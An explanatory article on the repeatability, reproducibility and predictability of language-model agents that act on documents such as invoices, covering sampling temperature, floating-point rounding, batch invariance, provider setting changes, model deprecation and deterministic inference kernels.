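# Predictability and repeatability of AI systems that act on documents

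## What it means for an AI system to act repeatably and predictably

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model (a program trained to continue text) chooses actions, carries them out through other software, reads the results and repeats this until the task ends. Businesses use agents to act on documents, for example by paying an invoice or issuing a refund in response to a customer's complaint. Such an agent is repeatable if it acts the same way when it receives the same document again, and predictable if people can tell beforehand what it will do.

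Most ordinary accounting software is so repeatable and predictable that people take these properties for granted. AI agents often lack them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide study by the AI company Anthropic of more than 80,000 people's views on AI. Participants raised unreliability more often than any other concern, although the category was broad and included invented facts, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

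The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an AI agent more broadly, as any automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This would include a self-driving car. Most of the difficulty with repeatability starts with the particular way that agents built around a language model get from input to action.

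### From a document to an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed list. Software converts the invoice into tokens and places them after the agent's standing instructions and a description of the tools it may use. The model then computes a score, or logit, for every token in the list. A sampling step turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A short paragraph takes about a hundred rounds.

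A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token *i* has the logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, "pay" with a logit of 2 and "hold" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "pay" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the share rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit. The output can still vary, because the logits can shift slightly with rounding in the arithmetic and with the other requests that a server handles at the same time. Since every token becomes part of the input for the next one, a single different token early on can change the rest of the text.

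Some of what the model produces is a tool call, a structured request made of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a payee and an amount. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, recognises the request, checks it, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text. The model goes on from there. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, writes one complete run as

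$$\tau = [(t_1, a_1, r_1), \ldots, (t_L, a_L, r_L)]$$

where each *t* is a tool name, each *a* its arguments and each *r* the result that came back. The number of steps, *L*, can differ between runs on the same input. The results belong in the record because later steps depend on them: a run that looked up the supplier's history has material in its text that another run may lack.

A model's tool call is only text until the harness executes it. Rewording the explanation of a refusal may cost a company nothing, but a different call to a payment tool can change the amount paid by the full value of the invoice.

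### An invoice with two readings

For example, an agent that decides whether to pay suppliers receives an invoice for €4,800, which includes a €100 delivery charge. The purchase order, the record of what the company agreed to buy, is for €4,500. Company policy allows payment of up to 5% over the order, so the maximum payment is €4,725.

The policy has no rule on delivery charges. If delivery counts, the invoice is €300, or 6.7%, over the order, and the agent should hold it for a person to review. If delivery does not count, the amount to compare is €4,700, which is 4.4% over, and the agent should pay. One reason to count delivery is that the company never agreed to spend that money. One reason to exclude it is that a tolerance of this kind may exist to absorb small differences in price and quantity, and freight is neither.

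The agent has to choose which amount to compare with the ceiling somewhere in the text it generates, perhaps in a few tokens. Once it has written "invoice total of €4,800" or "goods value of €4,700", the outcome is mostly determined. An invoice for €4,510 would be easier because it falls under the ceiling on both readings, as would one for €9,000, which exceeds it on both. How repeatable an agent looks therefore depends a good deal on how many of its documents are close to such a limit.

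### Determinism, repeatability and reproducibility

Determinism, the strictest of the properties, means that identical inputs and starting conditions always give identical outputs. Aviation has long relied on it, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the US regulator requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software. For an agent, the starting conditions include the settings, the state of the company's database and everything the tools return. If someone amends the purchase order between two runs, the input has changed, so a different action is not evidence against determinism. A single unexplained exception is enough to refute determinism. Agreement over a finite number of replays, as Khatchadourian puts it, is an observation under stated conditions and not proof about future executions, so proof of determinism would have to come from the way the system is built.

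Repeatability and reproducibility are matters of degree, and both terms come from the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), through which eight international organisations maintain a common vocabulary, defines both in terms of *measurement precision*, the "closeness of agreement" between values from replicate measurements on the same or similar objects under specified conditions. *Measurement repeatability* is "measurement precision under a set of repeatability conditions of measurement", and *measurement reproducibility* is "measurement precision under reproducibility conditions of measurement", so the two differ only in their conditions.

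A laboratory meets JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* when it repeats a measurement within a short time with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. JCGM's reproducibility conditions include different locations, operators and measuring systems. A note adds that a specification should state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

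These definitions apply fairly directly to agents. In a repeatability test, the agent processes the same invoice several times within an hour or so, with the same model version, instructions, tools, settings and data. A reproducibility test deliberately changes something, such as the hardware or the software version, and measures how far the actions still agree. Two complications have no close parallel in weighing a piece of metal. First, a company that rents a model over the internet may not know whether the provider changed the hardware between two requests, so its repeatability test may partly be a reproducibility test. Second, the agent changes the thing being tested. After the first run pays the invoice, the second may find it marked as paid, which is why Khatchadourian's protocol resets the simulated surroundings between attempts when tools can modify them.

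It is also unclear what "closeness" means when the result is "pay" or "hold". Laboratories usually express precision as a standard deviation or a similar figure, but there is no such distance between two labels. Measurement scientists call this kind of property nominal. IUPAC, the chemists' union, already applies repeatability to nominal properties. Its *repeatability condition* lists the same things to keep constant, with "examination" in place of "measurement". ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition of the JCGM vocabulary that went to a vote between April and July 2026, retains repeatability and reproducibility and adds a chapter on nominal properties. The definitions therefore apply to an agent's decisions, but a count of how often runs agree has to replace the usual statistics.

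### Predictability and robustness

Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do, including on inputs it has not yet seen. An ISO/IEC standard lists it as an aspect of trustworthiness, along with robustness, reliability, controllability, explainability and transparency. The standard also uses "prediction" to mean the primary output of an AI system when given input data, which is different from a person's forecast of what the system will do.

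People may want to predict different things about an AI system. A clerk may want to know whether the agent will hold a particular invoice, while a manager may care more about results over a year. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability broadly, as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, at any scale from one user's query to the direction of the whole field.

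Feeling able to predict a system is a poor substitute for being able to predict it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured both in 200 participants who worked with a sentiment classifier, a program that labels the mood of a text. When the researchers made the classifier more random, participants' forecasts of its behaviour got worse, but their sense of its predictability did not fall. Explanations of the classifier's outputs changed that sense without changing the accuracy of the forecasts. Participants' sense of predictability did help to predict who forecast correctly. But a classifier is much simpler than an agent with a payment tool, and a finance team that wants to know whether its agent is predictable would do better to write down forecasts for new invoices and count how many are correct.

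Schuff and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the theory of uncertainty that shows how predictability depends on repeatability. A clerk's uncertainty about the agent is epistemic when it comes from having seen too few of the agent's decisions, and aleatory when it comes from chance in the system itself. More experience reduces only the epistemic kind. Suppose the agent pays the €4,800 invoice in 90% of runs and holds it in the other 10%. A clerk who knows these rates exactly can do no better than to forecast "pay" every time, and will be wrong in one run out of ten.

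Rabanser and colleagues use "predictable" in another sense, to describe an agent that can recognise when it is likely to fail. They ask the agent how confident it is in each task and compare its answer with the outcome. Calibration is how well confidence matches the success rate, so tasks with a stated confidence of 80% should succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether successes tend to have higher stated confidence than failures. Their summary score, based on the Brier score, combines both. To calculate it, they count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, square the gap between that number and the stated confidence, average the squares over all tasks and subtract the average from 1. A perfect agent would score 1. A failure at 95% confidence contributes a squared gap of about 0.9 to the average.

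Calibration, or how well an agent's confidence matches how often it is right, is useful to know because invoices on which the agent has low confidence can be sent to a person. But a poorly calibrated agent can still be easy for people to predict. If an agent wrongly pays every invoice that has a delivery charge, with 95% confidence, it is very poorly calibrated on those invoices, yet any clerk who has watched it for a week can forecast what it will do with the next one. It seems best to use "predictability" for what people can foresee and "calibration" when discussing the agent's own confidence.

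Robustness is how little behaviour changes when the input or the surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues give the examples of a database returning its fields in a different order, a date appearing in another format, and a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". On the invoice, the delivery charge might move from its own line to a footer. An agent could always pay the footer version and always hold the other, which would make it perfectly repeatable on each version but not robust.

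Rabanser and colleagues score robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy after such a change by its accuracy before, and capping the result at 1. This ratio can miss changes in how the agent handles individual invoices. If an agent handles 80 out of 100 invoices correctly before the change and a different 80 afterwards, it scores 1, even though its action may have changed on as many as 40 invoices. An agent can also be robust, repeatable and predictable without being useful, for example if it holds every invoice it receives.

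### Where the properties come apart

Suppose the finance director now rules that delivery counts, but the agent keeps leaving it out. It wrongly pays the €4,800 on every run. JCGM warns that people sometimes say "precision" when they mean accuracy. The two need separate words because an agent's runs can agree completely on the wrong action, as they do here. The agent is also predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure can be foreseeable.

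Errors are easier to catch when they are predictable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices exceed the ceiling only because of delivery charges. An agent that errs on those 50 and an agent that errs on 50 at random are both 95% accurate, and, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, accuracy alone does not distinguish them. Yet the company can eliminate the systematic errors by sending every invoice with a delivery charge to a clerk, while no such rule will catch the random ones.

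A program can also be repeatable but unpredictable. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any text into a string of bits, and the widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 of them. The same text gives the same bits on any computer, but changing one character changes about half of them, and nobody knows a practical way to predict the result without doing the calculation. Suppose a program pays an invoice when the last bit of the invoice's hash is 0 and holds it when the last bit is 1. The program is deterministic, repeatable and reproducible, but a clerk guessing its next decision would do no better than chance, and an extra space in the supplier's address would reverse the decision about half the time.

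*Predictability*, an essay on real-time computing, objects to engineers who treat "predictable" and "deterministic" as synonyms, but then places determinism at the maximum end of the scale of predictability. The hash program does not belong there for a clerk with no computer, who cannot predict its output. Someone who can run the program beforehand can find out the output, which is a practical attraction of determinism. A company could give a copy of the agent the same data, disconnect the payment tool, and learn what the real one would do. But it could do this only for one invoice at a time, after the invoice had arrived, so how the agent would handle next month's invoices would remain a matter of judgement. Freezing the model does not change that. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) notes that unpredictability is also intrinsic to "frozen" systems, which do not learn while in operation.

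Finally, consider an agent that holds the €4,800 invoice on every run but explains why differently each time. One explanation mentions the 6.7% excess, another the €75 above the ceiling. The agent's text is not deterministic, but its action is fully repeatable, and anyone who has seen a few runs can forecast it. The varying explanations are harmless in an internal log, but if the agent emails them to the supplier, they become part of its action.

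A claim that a system took "the same action" needs to state the level of comparison. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 ran three times on an invented data record with a negative trade price, and the recorded decision was "quarantine" each time. The agent also called a tool to escalate the case to a person in one run, but not in the other two. Even the decisions may not have matched, because the test software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's output, and the logs do not mark where it did so. Conversely, in three compliance cases, another model, GPT-OSS 20B, called the same tools in the same order on every run but reached different decisions.

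## Why the same request can produce different outputs

An agent can receive the same invoice twice, with the same instructions and the same database, and pay it the first time but hold it the second. The software may have drawn a different token at random. The result can also differ at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, because the model's scores depend slightly on the server's hardware and on how busy the server is. The provider may also have replaced the model between the two runs. A company that rents its model over the internet can control only some of these causes.

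### Random draws

At any temperature above zero, some variation is intentional. If the agent pays the €4,800 invoice in 90% of runs and holds it in the rest, two runs will make the same decision 82% of the time (both pay in 81% of pairs, and both hold in 1%). The wording around the decision will vary much more. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step of a 100-token paragraph, only 37% of runs will choose the most likely token every time.

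Many model services have offered two further settings that narrow the draw. Top-k restricts it to the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. If "pay" has a probability of 90%, a top-p of 0.8 leaves it as the only candidate, so the agent would pay on every run.

A system that uses random sampling can still be repeatable. Software generates its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Fixing the seed therefore makes every draw repeatable, but only if the probabilities are also the same. Suppose the software picks "pay" whenever its random number is below the probability of "pay". If the random number is 0.8995, the agent pays at a probability of 0.900 and holds at 0.899. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this kind of difference,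 which arises earlier, in the arithmetic that produces the probabilities.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating point, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each operation. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 is 1,253.4, which the computer rounds to 1,250. Because of this rounding, a total can depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

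A model computes each logit by adding up thousands of products. For a miniature version, suppose the logit of "pay" is the sum of 10 and four small contributions of 0.04. The exact answer is 10.16. If a three-digit computer adds the contributions to the 10 one at a time, it gets 10.04, rounds this back to 10.0, and does the same thing three more times:

$$(((10.0 + 0.04) + 0.04) + 0.04) + 0.04 \rightarrow 10.0$$

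If it adds the small numbers together first, they become large enough to survive the rounding:

$$10.0 + (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 10.0 + 0.16 \rightarrow 10.2$$

Horace He shows the same effect on a real computer in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. He got 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

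That test used a format with about 16 significant digits. Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits, so the three-digit example isn't much of an exaggeration. Graphics processors usually keep the running total of a sum in a more precise format and round at the end, which reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### Why parallel threads are not to blame

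Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. The usual explanation for why the order might change between two runs of the same program on the same input is that graphics processors (GPUs) work on many parts of a calculation at once. If 100 cores each add one part of a sum to the total as soon as that part is ready (an operation called an atomic add), the order depends on which core finishes first, and that varies unpredictably from run to run.

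He accepts that atomic adds would have this effect, but argues that language models almost never use them when they generate text. A GPU usually has many separate sums to compute, so each core can add up a whole sum in a fixed order. When the GPU must divide a sum between cores, it can still fix the order. For 100 numbers, it might compute five subtotals of 20 numbers and then always add the subtotals in the same sequence. This slows the computation very little, so most software libraries now use such methods.

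Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers, each with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, 1,000 times on a GPU. The calculation uses floating-point arithmetic and runs many operations in parallel, but all the results were identical to the last bit.

On this account, a model server is deterministic in the strict sense that it returns the same outputs whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests together. But a customer sends only one of those requests and knows nothing about the others.

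### How a busy server can change a decision

Servers process requests in batches because a GPU works more efficiently on many at once. The batch size depends on how many customers are sending requests at that moment, and it affects how the GPU divides its work. When the batch is large, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, and each core can handle whole sums. When it is small, many cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several of them to save time. The software may also switch to a hardware instruction that adds numbers in a different order.

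Thinking Machines demonstrated this by multiplying a single row of numbers by a large table, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows do not affect the first row's result, but the two results differed by as much as 1,669. The gap was this large because each result was a sum of 4,096 products, some close to a million in size, which mostly cancelled out. Each calculation gave the same result every time it ran.

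The calculation lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests the server processes with it. With most software for multiplying tables of numbers, only the size of the batch affects the result, not a request's position within it. Lacking batch invariance doesn't mean that text leaks from one customer to another. He expects the same problem on ordinary processors and Google's specialised AI chips, not just on GPUs.

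The server can also divide the same request in different ways. Servers often store intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as an agent's standing instructions, to avoid repeating the work. Suppose the software handles tokens in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens stored and 48 new. Processing the two groups separately takes three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, while processing all 128 together takes only four. The blocks begin and end in different places, so the order of addition changes. An agent's second run could therefore differ from its first merely because the server still had the instructions stored.

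A tiny change in the logits usually has no effect on the output, because one token is well ahead of the others. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the logit of "hold" is 10.1 whatever the server's load, and the logit of "pay" is the sum from the three-digit example. When the server is busy, one core adds all five numbers in sequence and gets 10.0, so "hold" is ahead. When the server is quiet, it splits the sum between two cores. One has the 10 and the other adds up the four small contributions, so the combined total is 10.2 and "pay" is ahead.

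At a temperature of 1, the difference would hardly be noticeable. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "pay" rises from 47.5% in the afternoon to 52.5% at night. At a temperature of zero, it rises from 0% to 100%. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but when the scores are close enough, a very small change in them reverses the output completely.

Rounding errors in a real model are usually smaller than in this example, so the tie would have to be closer for them to change the output. The €9,000 invoice exceeds the ceiling on both readings of the policy, so the decision on it should stay the same if the model can apply the policy at all. The €4,800 invoice is less certain. Both readings are defensible, but the model may make one much more probable than the other. Even then, a near-tie could occur earlier, at a token that seems unimportant, such as one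 that determines whether the answer starts with the invoice total or the value of the goods.

### Eighty texts from one request

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large, publicly available language model, with the temperature set to zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

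All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 answers also diverged from one another later, and the most common full answer appeared only 78 times.

When the company replaced the standard GPU programs with batch-invariant versions, all 1,000 answers were the same. This is the best evidence that batching, rather than some other fault, caused the variation. However, the test involved only one model and one question, and a thousand-token biography can vary harmlessly in many more ways than a decision to pay or hold. The test shows that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical text, but it provides little evidence about how often an agent would change its action.

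Longer outputs are more likely to diverge because every token is another opportunity to do so. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping to a different one, about 5% of 50-token outputs would contain at least one flip, compared with 63% of 1,000-token outputs. Many current models write out long reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. An agent built on such a model may therefore produce thousands of tokens before its first tool call, even if the call is only a line long.

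### What hardware does to reasoning models

Models that write out their working in this way are called reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a comparison of answers across different batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and types of GPU. With more GPUs, the software divides the sums between more machines, and a different type of GPU may add numbers in a different order.

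For one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, these changes shifted accuracy by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens. The model ran in bfloat16 and always took the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the variation. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding. A minor difference in an early token leads to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

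These are the largest effects for a small model, and a bigger one may be steadier. But the 9% may understate how many answers changed, because newly wrong and newly right answers cancel out in an accuracy figure, as they do in Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score. The variation in length is also a practical problem, because customers usually pay by the token and wait while the model generates them.

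These are failures of reproducibility because the researchers changed the conditions on purpose. But a customer whose provider sends each request to whichever type of GPU is free would see them as failures of repeatability.

### Seeds and fingerprints

Customers have long asked providers for repeatable outputs. In November 2023, OpenAI responded with two features for some of its models, which it described in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). One let customers choose the seed for the random draws. The other gave each response a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced it. OpenAI expected to change its server configuration a few times a year, and a new fingerprint would alert customers when it did.

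The company promised only a "best effort" to sample deterministically. It wrote that if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match, outputs will "mostly be identical", with a "small chance" that they differ.

In its own demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, using the same seed and a temperature of zero. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but they included four different texts, ranging from 72 to 113 tokens. One opened with a headline that the others didn't have.

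OpenAI still concluded that the seed had made the results much more consistent. A measure of the average difference in meaning between the texts was 0.045, down from 0.114 in five earlier runs without a seed. But those earlier runs also used a temperature of 0.7 rather than zero. At a temperature of zero there is no random draw for a seed to control, so the improvement probably came from the lower temperature.

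Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, offered the same two features. Its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* describes a cleaner comparison, which kept the temperature at 0.7 and varied only whether the seed was fixed. Without a fixed seed, three requests for a story about the beginning of the universe gave three different openings. With a fixed seed, two of the three stories were identical, and the third matched them for two sentences before it diverged. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that fixing the seed makes outputs more repeatable when there is a random draw.

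Microsoft warns that some variability is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint are the same, and that requests that allow longer outputs are generally less deterministic. Length would have this effect if each token carries a small risk of divergence.

Other providers make similar reservations. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* offers a "best effort" but no guarantee. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, warns that updates to a model may invalidate a seed. It also says that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". This is not true in general, as the 80 texts about Feynman show. It could be true of Cohere's own servers if they run batch-invariant software, but the company's only demonstration is of a fixed seed, where two requests for a random word both produced "onomatopoeia".

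### Controls that providers have withdrawn

Users can no longer set the temperature to zero on many of the newest models, although much of the advice about repeatable outputs begins with that step.

According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. Anthropic recommends guiding the model with instructions instead, and notes that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". This is true, but a temperature of 0 can still make outputs more repeatable. With the pay and hold logits of 2 and 1 from the first section, a temperature of 1 produces "hold" in 27% of runs, while a temperature of 0 produces it only if a rounding error closes the gap of 1 between the logits.

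Google announced a similar change in July 2026, saying that Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later Gemini models would ignore the three settings, and that future generations would reject them with an error. This rule covers Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October 2026, so customers can't expect setting its temperature to zero to have any effect. For a payment agent, an error is better than an ignored setting because it stops the program and somebody has to look into it. If the model ignores the setting, the company may go on believing that it has switched off the randomness.

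OpenAI has restricted the temperature setting since at least GPT-5. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, quotes an error message showing that GPT-5 mini accepted only the default temperature of 1. Some later GPT-5 versions accepted other values, but only with reasoning switched off. A company that wants to use GPT-6 should send a test request before it designs anything that depends on a temperature setting.

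Google suggests two substitutes. One is to write explicit rules for the task into the model's instructions. This could help a good deal with the €4,800 invoice. A rule that delivery charges count towards the total should push the logits of "pay" and "hold" far apart, making a random draw or a rounding error unlikely to change the outcome. The other, in Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*, is to set how much the model thinks and to specify a schema, which is a fixed format for the output. A schema can restrict the answer to "pay" or "hold" with an amount attached, but the answer can still vary between runs because both are valid.

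Anthropic has also withdrawn forced tool use, which let a customer's request require the model to call either a particular tool or any one of those available. A harness might use this to make sure that every run ends with a recorded decision. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model returns an error if a request tries to force a tool, and its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists the same restriction for that smaller model. Customers can still turn on a "strict" mode, which makes the arguments of a tool call fit the required format. But the model decides whether to make the call, so one run might record a decision to hold the invoice while another only writes a paragraph about it. Anthropic advises customers to state in the instructions when the tool applies.

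Customers can't switch off Opus 5.5's thinking either. They can only choose an effort level, and the model determines how much it writes at each level. Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that stops it from thinking before it responds. If longer outputs diverge more often, as Microsoft warns, Opus 5.5's mandatory thinking may make its text less repeatable. But it may also make the final decision more consistent, if different lines of reasoning tend to reach the same conclusion. The only way to find out which effect is stronger is to run the agent repeatedly.

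### When the model behind the name changes

The model version is the most important thing a customer can still hold fixed. Providers give their models two kinds of names, aliases and pinned names. An alias such as "gemini-flash-latest" refers to whichever model the provider currently prefers. Google pointed this one to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so an agent that used the alias changed models twice in four months without any change to its own software. A pinned name refers to only one version. OpenAI's pinned names often include a date, as in "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic has dropped the date from its newer names but confirms that "claude-opus-5" is fixed.

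Pinning the model version doesn't keep the batch size, hardware or server software constant. OpenAI provided a fingerprint because the company might change its infrastructure without changing the model's name.

A pinned model version is also available only until the provider retires it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants. Preview models may disappear after about two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. In June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after the date in its name. Auditors may question a payment years after a company made it, and by then nobody may be able to run the agent's original model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep a model for longer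 by buying dedicated capacity.

A shutdown is at least easy to notice, because requests to the old model fail. Google has sometimes redirected them instead. It made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026, then deprecated it on 8 October and began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that requested Gemini 3.7 Flash by its full name would have kept making decisions about invoices, but with a different model. The results of any repeatability test the company ran in September would no longer have applied to the system it was using.

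Deliberately moving to a new model version can change default settings as well as the weights. A request to Claude Opus 5 that doesn't specify an effort level runs at "high", but the default for Opus 5.5 is "medium". If a company switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 by changing only the model name in its software, the new model will process each invoice at a lower effort level unless the company has set the level itself.

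A company can avoid most of these changes by running a model with public weights on its own machines. It can then keep the same version for as long as it likes, set the temperature and seed, and decide when to replace the hardware. It also controls the software that adds up the numbers, which it would have to change to get exactly the same output from the same request every time.

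## How a model's computation can be made exactly repeatable

A company that runs a model on its own machines can get identical output every time it sends the same request. To do so, it has to stop the server's load from changing the order in which the software adds numbers. It can replace the parts of the software that change the order, or it can keep the fast standard parts and either control how the server groups its work or check the results afterwards. Nearly all of these methods slow the server. In published measurements, the increase in time per token ranges from 4% to a factor of ten.

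### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Many kernels treat each number separately, so the server's load doesn't affect their results. Only operations that add up many numbers can give results that change with the load. In a language model, these are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels for all three so that the order of addition for one request never depends on the other requests in the batch.

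Normalisation is the simplest. Inside the model, each token is a list of several thousand numbers, and an operation called RMSNorm rescales the list to keep the numbers in a steady range:

$$y_i = w_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}$$

Here *x* is the list, *n* is its length and *w* is a set of weights the model learned in training. Order matters only in the sum under the square root. The usual kernel gives each token's list to one core. If there are more tokens than cores, each core works through several lists in turn, which leaves the order within each list unchanged. If there are fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores, which changes the order. A batch-invariant kernel leaves the spare cores idle. The lost speed is usually tolerable because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

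In matrix multiplication, each core computes a rectangular tile of the result. A 1,024-by-1,024 result divided into 128-by-128 tiles has only 64 tiles, so at most 64 cores have work. One version of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 114 cores. The batch-invariant kernel leaves the other cores idle and uses one tile size and one hardware instruction for every batch.

Thinking Machines lost about 20% of the speed of Nvidia's library this way. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a larger loss with the same kernels on a matrix from Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model. Nvidia's library peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194, partly because the kernel doesn't use some newer hardware features.

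### Why attention needs pieces of a fixed size

Attention is the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. The server stores numbers called keys and values for every token so far, and for each new token it computes a weighted sum over all of them, so the sum grows with the document. When the model is writing one token at a time for a few customers, there is little other work to divide among the processor's cores. A single core would take a long time to compute the sum for a long contract, so the kernel has to split it across several cores.

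The usual method is to decide how many pieces would keep the GPU busy and then divide the entries evenly. With 1,000 entries and four pieces, each core gets 250. The number of pieces can change with the load, but even always using four wouldn't make the result repeatable. If the server processes tokens 901 to 1,000 of a document together, the kernel splits 1,000 entries after entries 250, 500 and 750. If the server processes token 901 alone, the kernel splits 901 entries after about 225, 450 and 675. Token 901 attends to the same 901 entries in both cases, but the kernel groups them differently, so rounding may produce a different result.

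Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces and let their number vary. At a size of 256, the 1,000 entries split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The boundaries for token 901 fall at 256, 512 and 768 whether the server processes it alone or with other tokens. The server also writes new keys and values into the store before attention starts, so 80 stored entries and 48 new ones form a single run of 128.

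These three kernels made all 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman identical. To measure how much they slow a model down, the company had a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42.

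### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both vLLM and its main open-source rival, SGLang, have since added a mode built on these ideas. A company can turn it on with a single setting.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic version of SGLang, which required changes to how the server divides long prompts as well as to the kernels. Suppose two customers each send a prompt of 6,000 tokens, the server reads at most 8,192 tokens per round, and attention processes each prompt in pieces of 2,048. The ordinary scheduler fills the first round with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt's second piece after 144 tokens. Where this cut falls depends on the length of the first prompt. The deterministic scheduler cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so that whole piece waits for the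 next round.

In 50 trials per test with Qwen3-8B, ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with two of its three supported attention programs. LMSYS called this "significantly slower" and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the documentation for the model-training library verl, gives a typical throughput loss of 10–30% and similarly recommends leaving full determinism off in production training.

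Deterministic mode can slow a server that receives a steady stream of requests by more than these averages. If requests arrive faster than the server can complete them, a queue builds up, and each request must also wait for those ahead of it. When Gond and colleagues sent SGLang 12 requests a second, deterministic mode raised the median completion time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests a second, the median rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds.

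*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst slowdowns, measured on two larger models running on four GPUs. Each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. The largest slowdowns came from runs in which the queue never stopped growing, so a company with spare capacity should expect smaller ones.

Xin and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the slowdown. They observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server uses the batch size to choose kernels and their settings. The deterministic modes remove that choice by using a single conservative kernel for each operation. Detent analyses the code that makes the choice, finds the smallest set of values through which the batch affects it, and fixes them. There are six such values for Llama 3.1 70B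 and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Detent then takes 10 to 20 minutes to find the fastest values for the company's typical traffic.

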